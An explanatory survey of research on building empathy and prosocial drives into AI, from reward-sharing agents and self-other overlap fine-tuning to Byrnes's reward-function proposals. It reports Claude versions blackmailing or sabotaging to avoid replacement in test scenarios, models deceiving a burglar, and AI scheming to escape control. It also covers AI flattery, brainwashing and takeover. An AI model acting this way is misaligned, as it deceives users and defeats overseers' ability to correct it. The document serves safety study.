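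value = β × (value of my place) + (1 − β) × (value to me of your place).

The programmers set β, which they call selfishness. Suppose a robot can make one of two moves. The first is worth 10 to the robot but leaves a cat in a place where the robot itself would expect only 2. The second is worth 8 to the robot and leaves the cat in a place where the robot would expect 9. With β = 0.9, the moves score 9.2 and 8.1, so the robot chooses the first. With β = 0.5, they score 6 and 8.5, so it chooses the second.

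In the experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made survival easier because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

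In Empathic DQN, the robot generalizes to estimate the value of being in the cat's place, but the programmers decided that this value should count and had it added to the training target at every step. Further training therefore doesn't weaken the robot's concern for the cat the way it weakens ordinary spillover. Because the programmers built this concern in, Empathic DQN is not evidence that concern arises by default. They also wrote the code that swaps the robot's and the cat's places, which uses the cat's position even when the robot cannot see the cat.

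The method also assumes that the cat's rewards are like the robot's. This is reasonable for collisions and falls, and Bussmann and colleagues propose the method mainly for harms of that kind. But a robot rewarded for reaching charging stations would make sure the cat reached one too, even though the cat has no use for it.

*EMOTE*, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, tries to remove that assumption. Its example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. In EMOTE, a network changes the other agent's situation as little as possible until the learning agent would act in it as the other agent did. The learning agent's own value function then rates the changed situation, and the program treats this rating as the other agent's. In one set of games, the learning agent collects red pellets while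 others collect pellets of their own, so it can learn that they value their pellets as it values red ones. The learning agent trains on a mixture of its own reward and the rewards it has inferred for the others, and the designer again chooses the weights.

EMOTE can therefore handle different and even opposing preferences. But it assumes that for everything one agent values, the other values something about as much. If an agent using EMOTE values nothing more than a red pellet, it would estimate that a mother values her daughter only about as much as it values the pellet. EMOTE also infers what others value from what they do, so if a smoker is desperate to quit but keeps smoking, it would infer only that they like cigarettes.

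### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

Self-other overlap fine-tuning works on a model's internal activity instead of its estimates of reward. Fine-tuning means giving a model that already works some additional training. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used pairs of short prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one pair, the first prompt begins with the model having the goal of stealing an item and needing to suggest a room to itself. In the second, Bob has the goal and the model needs to suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both, and training reduces the difference between its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, at one chosen layer:

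loss = average of (a_self − a_other)².

The training doesn't specify a correct answer, and the prompts don't describe what is in any room.

The researchers then tested the models on a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal the same expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers trained each of three models five times and tested each trained model on 250 versions of the story, with rooms and objects that had not appeared in training. They also tried two less similar stories, a treasure hunt and an escape from a locked house. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

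| Model | Burglar story, before | With a request to be honest | After overlap training | Treasure hunt, before and after | Escape room, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 100 → 99.7 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 6.6 |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

The models could still tell themselves apart from others. In another test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to report where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma got this right every time, and CalmeRys 95.2% of the time. Scores on a general test of conversation barely changed for Mistral and fell by less than half a point for the other two.

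These are large effects for a method that never rewards an honest answer. But the deception rates depend on the prompt's wording. Changing the burglar's name, the stated goal and the final question lowered Mistral's rate to 40.4% before any overlap training. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall in deception from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model.

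It is also unclear how much the overlap contributed to the drop in deception. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other activations across one type of layer stayed at 0.527 after training, although deception had almost disappeared. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured a different type of layer and found a drop from 11 to 7.67. Michael Vaiana, a co-author, adds that in toy problems it is "trivially easy" to bring the loss close to zero in a model that can still tell self from other.

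Vaiana was replying to a critic he calls Steve, apparently Byrnes, who thought the result unsurprising. Steve argued that a model gives the obvious answer, the room with the valuable object, when asked which room to suggest to itself. If training makes it process the question about Bob in the same way, it will give Bob that answer too. Vaiana objected that the loss pushes the activations for the two questions toward each other, so he would have expected the model to end up choosing each room about equally often. Instead, honest answers predominated in model after model. He added that if this is because honest answers are more obvious, designers should take advantage of it.

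That reply is reasonable, but it makes the result seem to be more about easy answers than about empathy. The critic also pointed out that realistic deception by language models looks more like flattery, or pretending to share the trainers' goals, and that ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers might have worked just as well. Vaiana agreed that the team had not shown robust generalization across behaviors and that it should probably compare the two methods in future. He mentioned very preliminary signs that overlap training reduces such pretense. In the discussion under *WynnWillow's Shortform* (WynnWillow, 2026), a reader listed an August 2026 follow-up whose title reports less deception at scale but "uneven" generalization.

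Even complete success on the burglar story would not show that a model cares about Bob. Bob and the model have the same target, so a model that has adopted Bob's goal would send him to the same room as one that projects its own goal onto him. A better test would have Bob looking for his cheap umbrella while the model's goal is the diamond. If overlap training makes the model direct him to the diamond, it has learned projection.

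Carauleanu's team also tried the method on a simulated agent that knew which of two landmarks was the real goal. A second agent did not know and tended to follow the first. The team had rewarded the first agent for luring the second to the fake landmark, and kept that reward while adding the overlap loss. The first agent's behavior came to resemble that of an agent with no incentive to deceive.

So overlap can persist under a reward that favors deception, at least while the designers keep imposing the overlap. But in this experiment, the "self" activations came from situations with the other agent out of view, and the "other" activations from the same situations with that agent added. Making them similar teaches the agent to act as if the other agent were absent, so it won't set traps for that agent or rescue it from one.

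### A robot with a human mirror

Heyes's theory suggests a different approach, which roboticists tried long before anyone fine-tuned a language model for empathy. In 2007 Ayako Watanabe, Masaki Ogino and Minoru Asada gave a robot an internal state that changed in response to events and showed in its facial expression. A human caregiver copied or exaggerated the expression, as parents do with babies, and the robot learned to associate its current state with the caregiver's expression. After training, seeing a person's expression produced the corresponding state in the robot, which then showed it on its own face. Asada later proposed treating this kind of contagion as an early stage in the development of sympathy.

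This approach handles projection better because the robot responds to how a person looks, so it doesn't have to assume that she enjoys what it enjoys. If she hates swimming, her face will show it, although a polite smile could fool the robot as it fools people.

Designers also have more control over the robot's experience than parents have over a baby's. An engineer can arrange for the robot to see a sad face whenever it is in its "sad" state and hardly ever otherwise. But that control ends once the robot is in somebody's home, where its owner will probably respond to its low-battery distress by getting irritated or plugging it in. If the robot is still learning, these new pairings will gradually weaken the old ones.

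The lack of a body is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot, which has no face for users to copy. Even the robot's "sadness" is a state that programmers defined, and it matters to the robot only if they connect it to something the robot seeks or avoids.

If designers build emotional contagion into a robot, so that catching someone's sadness acts as a punishment, the robot can escape the punishment by comforting the person, but turning its camera to the wall is easier. Similarly, a robot that catches happiness from smiles has an incentive to make people smile, but it could get the same reward from a photograph of a smile. Contagion might help a robot notice how people feel, but its designers would still have to make it want people to fare well, for instance by giving it and the people around it a shared stake in the outcome.

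### How far a trained character carries

Language model companies don't usually try to create empathy in either of these ways. They train a character, using examples and descriptions of good behavior, and hope the character carries over to new situations. This is a useful test of how much designers can rely on generalization, though not of shared feeling.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that older versions of Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios to protect their goals or avoid replacement. The most direct remedy, training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

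Training on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked as well with far less data, and it improved behavior more broadly on a separate assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

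The advice result is spillover in reverse, because these models learned what others should do and then applied it to themselves. Bad examples can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites work by Tice and colleagues in which training on documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse. Language models evidently transfer standards of conduct between themselves and others without having a body or a history of pain.

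The improvement in Claude persisted through further training by reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the later training mostly rewarded the character they had already trained. A harder test would be whether that character persists when kindness lowers the reward. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating.

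The character also seemed not to apply everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in December, was more pessimistic overall in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some kinds of training generalize much better than others, but it suggests that a model's success on fictional dilemmas is a poor guide to the rest of its behavior.

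Outside researchers have had mixed results too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. They found broad improvement in one open model but much weaker effects in others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

Researchers also can't predict very well what else will change when they train a trait. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to forecast how training a model on each of 24 traits would affect the others. The best outside entry's forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if blanks counted as predictions of no change. The highest possible score was about 0.85. Training a model for compassion and relying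 on generalization to produce other desired traits is therefore a considerable risk.

### When the learning stops

Byrnes's objection that learning soon corrects spillover applies less to most of today's language models, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. In the small model of spillover, another's meal was still worth about 0.09 to the learner after ten sweeps. If training had ended there, that value would not have changed, however many unrewarding meals the learner watched afterward.

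Designers could therefore try to stop training before the correction is complete, or add overlap at the very end. But training gives a model many chances to learn the difference between itself and others, and learning it usually improves performance. A model with fixed weights can also make inferences within a single conversation. It will distinguish itself from Bob, and it may infer that Bob's loss is its gain, even if its activations for itself and Bob overlap. Companies also keep retraining their models, so the weights are fixed only until the next version.

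Fixed weights also preserve errors that designers would like the model to correct. For example, a model may have learned to assume that everyone wants cheerful encouragement. If a grieving user corrects it, it may adjust for the rest of that conversation, but it will start the next one with the same assumption because its weights haven't changed. A person who made this mistake with a friend could learn from it permanently.

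Byrnes is mostly concerned with *brain-like AI*, which would keep learning about the world and revising its values throughout its lifetime, under a reward function that its designers built in. Such an AI would have years to learn that it gets no reward when other people eat. Its designers could keep adding an overlap loss, or keep counting the value of being in the other's place, as Empathic DQN does. But they would then be supplying a permanent social signal themselves, and would have to decide what it should respond to and how strongly.

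## Building prosocial AI by writing a social drive into the reward

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes points out that a brain-like AI's source code would contain a reward function, and that programmers could put whatever they liked there, including a permanent version of the social drive he thinks evolution gave people.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes predicts that an AI without a social drive in its reward would understand people but be indifferent to them. He calls this a "ruthless sociopath AI". It would learn to understand people whatever its goals, because predicting what they will do helps with almost any plan, but nothing in its reward would keep it caring how they felt. The prediction depends on his argument that spillover fades, and on the AI getting no lasting benefit from people's welfare.

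### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls on researchers to study the choice of reward as a subject in its own right. He writes that they have clarified the problem but have no good solution, and that they think too narrowly about what a reward function can look like.

Nearly all reward functions in the AI literature are what he calls "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on an agent's visible actions or the state of the world. Such a reward can punish an AI only for lies that are detected. In a companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, he argues that rewards of this kind eventually lead to scheming, in which an AI acts cooperative while it looks for a chance to escape control.

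Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for a lie that nobody notices and −10 for one that is caught. If overseers catch half of its lies, the average reward for a lie is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, so the AI should learn to be honest. But if it can predict which lies they will catch, it can tell only the others and get 1 each time. Better overseers give it fewer chances to lie undetected, but they don't change its goals.

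Byrnes compares this with a thought experiment about himself. An all-powerful being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that would vaporize a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to find out. He wouldn't press it. Even though nobody could punish him, thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel bad, because his reward system responds to what he believes as well as what he sees. He wants an AI's reward to work the same way.

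The example makes conscience look more reliable than it is, since people often accept small benefits that depend on distant suffering, usually by not thinking about it. Byrnes has also revised part of his explanation, which used to put more weight on how the brain stops updating its sense of compassion when nobody is present. He now says that pausing updates alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion, and that what matters is rewarding the right belief.

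To write such a reward, programmers would have to find the AI's concept of, say, "she is miserable" among a huge number of unlabeled variables. One approach is to give the AI emotions of its own and copy the way the brain may label them. Byrnes leans toward letting the AI watch a lot of people, for instance on YouTube, and then searching its network for the concepts it has formed.

Either way, programmers face a dilemma over the labels. If they keep updating them from new examples, the AI will eventually reach situations where the examples reward the wrong thing. If they stop, the labels will lose their meaning as the AI's concepts change. Byrnes has no solution, though he thinks programmers will mostly have to keep updating the labels.

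### Noticing a need and being affected by it

Simple simulations avoid the labeling problem by giving one agent direct access to another's internal state. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) built agents whose only goal was to keep their own energy near an ideal level. In the simplest task, only one of two agents had food, and at each step it could eat or pass the food to its partner. An agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it was fed, and the run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

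The food holder earned reward by reducing its *drive*, a measure of how far it was from the state it preferred. Drive was about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy. In some runs, the researchers coupled the two agents by using

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

Suppose the food holder has high energy and its partner has low energy. Without coupling, eating keeps the food holder's drive at 0.05. Passing the food raises its expected drive to about 0.35, because it might drop to low energy itself, so it should never pass. With coupling, eating leaves a total of 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.55, while passing lowers the expected total to about 0.37, so the food holder does better by passing.

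Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent that held food. One had no information about its partner, one observed its partner's energy, one was coupled to that energy without observing it, and one was coupled to it and observed it. Only the coupled agents learned to share. Those that could not observe their partner fed it too often, while those that could were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it. The results were similar when agents had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where either agent could get hurt and depend on the other for food.

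In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the same researchers removed direct access to the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers computed from its energy. The food holder learned to decode energy from expressions by using its own as examples, then applied that decoder to its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor task.

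| What the food holder did | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observed the partner's decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Was coupled to the decoded energy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Was coupled, and observed the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Was coupled, and observed the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that started at its ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed apparently gave away almost nothing. The results with untrained decoders are harder to explain. Coupled agents that used them kept the partner alive much longer than 333 steps, even though the decoders produced random readings of it. Yoshida and Man suggest this may be related to energy being continuous in the corridor, since it didn't happen in the simpler task.

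This design combines ideas from both sides of the debate about human empathy. The agent learns what expressions mean from its own experience, much as Heyes proposes people do, but the researchers programmed it to care, as Byrnes thinks evolution did with people. Reading expressions was also easier here because both agents produced them in exactly the same way. An AI that learned to read people from its own displays would have no guarantee that people express themselves the way it does.

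Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a small hand-written program that did no learning. When the agent could pass food immediately, it did so only if its partner's distress counted at least 0.91 times as much as its own. Sharing left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The sharing stopped when Sanyal switched off this coupling or fed it false information about the partner. When Sanyal raised the energy costs in a corridor task, no tested level of coupling made the agent help.

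The design of these simulations makes their results less surprising. Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's choices. Yoshida and Man's agents could have learned to use the information, but helping never increased their reward. The simulations do show that an agent can have accurate information about another's need and ignore it. But they are a weak test of Millidge's theory, because the partner's energy reached the network as a separate input, which left little reason for value to spill over.

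Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested agents whose partners could also make choices. They played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each agent valued an outcome at

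(1 − λ) × (own points) + λ × (partner's points).

Agents that predicted their partners but gave their points no weight (λ = 0) did not end up cooperating, even when they could learn about their partner as they played. When both agents had λ = 0.5, they cooperated in about 83% of rounds, and this rose to 99% at λ = 0.7. Learning about the partner did help agents with moderate concern, raising mutual cooperation from 1.5% to 19.5% at λ = 0.3.

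Concern also made agents easy to exploit. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it cooperated while its partner defected, and lost by 5 points a round. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5λ, so an agent cooperates if λ is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates as long as λ is above 0.2. Better predictions can't protect the agent with λ = 0.6, because it already expects the defection and still prefers to cooperate.

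### What sympathy gets wrong

*Sympathy Reward* is Byrnes's term for the reward or punishment a person gets from believing that someone they like feels good or bad. It is one product of the compassion / spite circuit. Copying it into an AI would also copy its failures, most of which he describes in *Social drives 1*.

The simplest failure is that, as with emotional contagion, an AI could escape the punishment by looking away instead of helping, for instance by arranging to work only with cheerful people. Byrnes suggests making it rewarding to pay attention to people, as he thinks it is for humans. But an AI that enjoyed paying attention to people for its own sake might pester those who wanted to be alone, or watch somebody suffer without helping.

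Dehumanizing is a subtler way to escape the same discomfort. A person can look at somebody who is suffering and see only a deformity or an automaton, or decide that the sufferer is unimportant or is really doing fine. An AI that thinks far faster than people might come to see people much as we see plants. Its designers could add fixed detectors for faces and speech that mark humans as mattering, and keep the AI from retraining them. But these detectors would miss people who don't resemble the training examples, and the AI could still decide that someone they did mark is doing fine.

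Sympathy can also turn into spite toward enemies, though this is not inevitable in people. A reader of *Social drives 1* cites a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them. These answers are weak evidence about what people would feel, but they suggest that other motives can at least outweigh spite.

The obvious way to prevent spite in an AI is to keep the friend-or-enemy sign positive. Byrnes thinks such an AI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that it might be bad at recognizing spite in others if it understands people's feelings through its own. In that case, it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, or some other way to learn the concept.

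Sympathy also favors pleasure over people's wishes. It gives a person some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to rescue her from a struggle she finds meaningful. A designer could instead reward the AI when people get what they want, rather than when they feel good. That would protect the friend who values her struggle, but the AI might find it easier to change people's wishes than to fulfill them. The AI would also have to choose between an addict's wish for a drug and their wish to quit.

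If an AI's reward depends on how people feel, they can control it by looking miserable. A customer who sobs at a refund bot may get more money than one who explains the problem calmly. Training the AI to discount emotional displays that benefit the person making them would cause it to fail many people in real need, because they also benefit from showing their distress. A rule for withdrawing help from those who exploit it would have protected Albarracin's cooperative agents, but withdrawing help by mistake could start feuds.

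Sympathy can attach to things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. A narrower detector would misdirect less sympathy, but it could exclude beings that do suffer. Byrnes is inclined to make an AI care specifically about people and to protect animals through people's wishes. He notes that people mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice. His approach would therefore do little for farm animals, since treating them better does require some sacrifice.

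### Wanting to be liked

People feel sympathy but seldom force happiness on their friends. Byrnes attributes much of this restraint to *Approval Reward*, which comes from the same circuit as sympathy when the other person is thinking about you. It makes being liked pleasant and being blamed painful. People can get some of this reward just by imagining how they look to others, and Byrnes suspects that some do so 10,000 times a day. He thinks this habit produces pride, a stable self-image and a wish to follow the norms of people one admires.

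An AI with only Sympathy Reward might drug everyone into bliss. If it also had Approval Reward, it might take pride in being an AI that respects people's choices. Pride helps because it concerns what one is doing now as well as how things turn out. For example, someone who tries to live up to a cartoon hero has no reason to brainwash the hero into liking them.

But real people are easier to manipulate than cartoon characters. A powerful AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. Even a weaker AI could learn flattery before honesty. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the listener's reaction always shows the AI how honest it seems.

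He also wondered for a long time whether decent behavior depends on some chance of getting caught. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligent AI might know that nobody would find out. But he also finds that he worries about getting caught even in lies the other person wouldn't mind, and hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares about being honest and correct, not just about his reputation. He thinks some motives of this kind could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

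Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. He may take up wine because people he admires love it, or he may love the taste and so come to admire people who share his enthusiasm. Byrnes thinks the first way, copying the people one admires, is the riskier way to train an AI, because it rewards whatever wins their approval, including deceit. He would rather start with a strong dislike of confusion and hope that it grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

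The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found. This is his favorite plan, although he expects it to fail. His evidence for it comes largely from his own temperament, and he is unsure how enjoying the truth leads to pride in telling it. He admits that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a convoluted plan. A love of truth doesn't guarantee kindness, so the plan still depends on the other social drives.

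### Is empathy a good enough target?

Some critics object to empathy itself as a target. Byrnes sees some truth in the psychologist Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy* (2016), because strong sympathy for one person can lead someone to harm others, or to comfort that person now in a way that leaves them worse off later. For example, a doctor who can't bear to frighten a child may put off a vaccination. An AI could avoid some of these harms by adding up the effects on everyone over time, but it would then be maximizing total pleasure, which is more dangerous the more powerful the AI is.

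Suppose an AI is built to maximize a lonely woman's pleasure. A visit from a friend scores 3 for pleasure and 3 for what she actually values, and a holiday with her family scores 5 for both. If the AI can arrange only these, it will serve her well by choosing the holiday. If it can also put her on a permanent opiate drip, which scores 100 for pleasure and −50 for what she values, it will choose the drip. Pleasure is a good guide to what she values until extreme options like the drip become available, and people acting out of sympathy have mostly had only ordinary options to choose from.

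Byrnes agrees that extremely strong Sympathy Reward would lead to something like this. Very weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect, so he argues that some strength in between should influence the AI without overwhelming everything else. That is probably true, but no single strength may be safe in every situation. The right setting for a household robot could be far too strong for an AI that can redesign society.

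A desire for pleasure could also prevail gradually. An AI that wanted universal bliss but respected social norms might shift those norms a little each year until people accepted the drip. Byrnes replies that an AI with enough foresight would notice what it was doing and object if it valued people's present way of life. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the AI's desire for bliss must eventually outweigh its other values. But it requires the AI to care about both bliss and people's present way of life when it considers the distant future, and nobody knows how to set that balance.

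His more general reply is that people are the only available example of a reward system that produces any kindness. If humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AIs presumably can too. But he also warns against copying human drives blindly. Humanity shows that such drives can work in people who develop in human bodies and cultures, among others with similar powers, but an AI would meet few of those conditions.

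### Keeping control instead

The alternative is to leave out social drives and build an AI that stays under human control. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* calls this "controlled AGI" and the approach with social drives "social-instinct AGI". Control is attractive because a designer wouldn't need to define a good life, and people could correct their mistakes.

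In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a simple version in which an AI judges each plan both by how well it achieves a goal and by whether people remain in control throughout. "Throughout" matters because an AI that wanted people only to *end up* in control could seize power now and hand it back later. Programmers would still have to find and label the AI's concept of control, which is much the same problem as labeling misery.

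An AI could instead learn what people want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes doubts that this would work with brain-like AI, because it isn't clear which parts of a learned world model correspond to anyone's values. He also isn't convinced that an AI that adopts one person's current wishes would do much to protect the world from superintelligence.

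Byrnes has similar doubts about training an AI to be a helpful assistant. If it seeks immediate approval, it will flatter its user, and if it seeks eventual approval, it may brainwash them. Flattery might do little harm if people could check the AI's work, but he argues that they can't check its work on the tasks that matter most, such as planning how to stop other groups from building dangerous AI.

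That answer depends heavily on the scenario he assumes, in which brain-like AI already exists, rival groups are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to pause development have failed. If the world had more time, an assistant that did only work that people could check might be much safer than one that cared about the future.

A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* recommends making AIs risk-averse, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would accept a small, certain payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a takeover, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replies that an AI tempted by a certain $500 might also give pleasing but useless advice to secure it. The commenter suggests delaying payment until the results are known, but if the advice was meant to prevent a catastrophe and failed, nobody may be left to withhold the money.

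Byrnes also expects that an AI that cared too much about the future would try to escape human control and take charge, while one that cared too little would do a poor job of working out what people should do. He tentatively believes that a level of concern between these extremes would avoid both problems, because some people seem to have found it. However, none of them has had the power of a superintelligent AI, so they are weak evidence that the same balance would hold in one.
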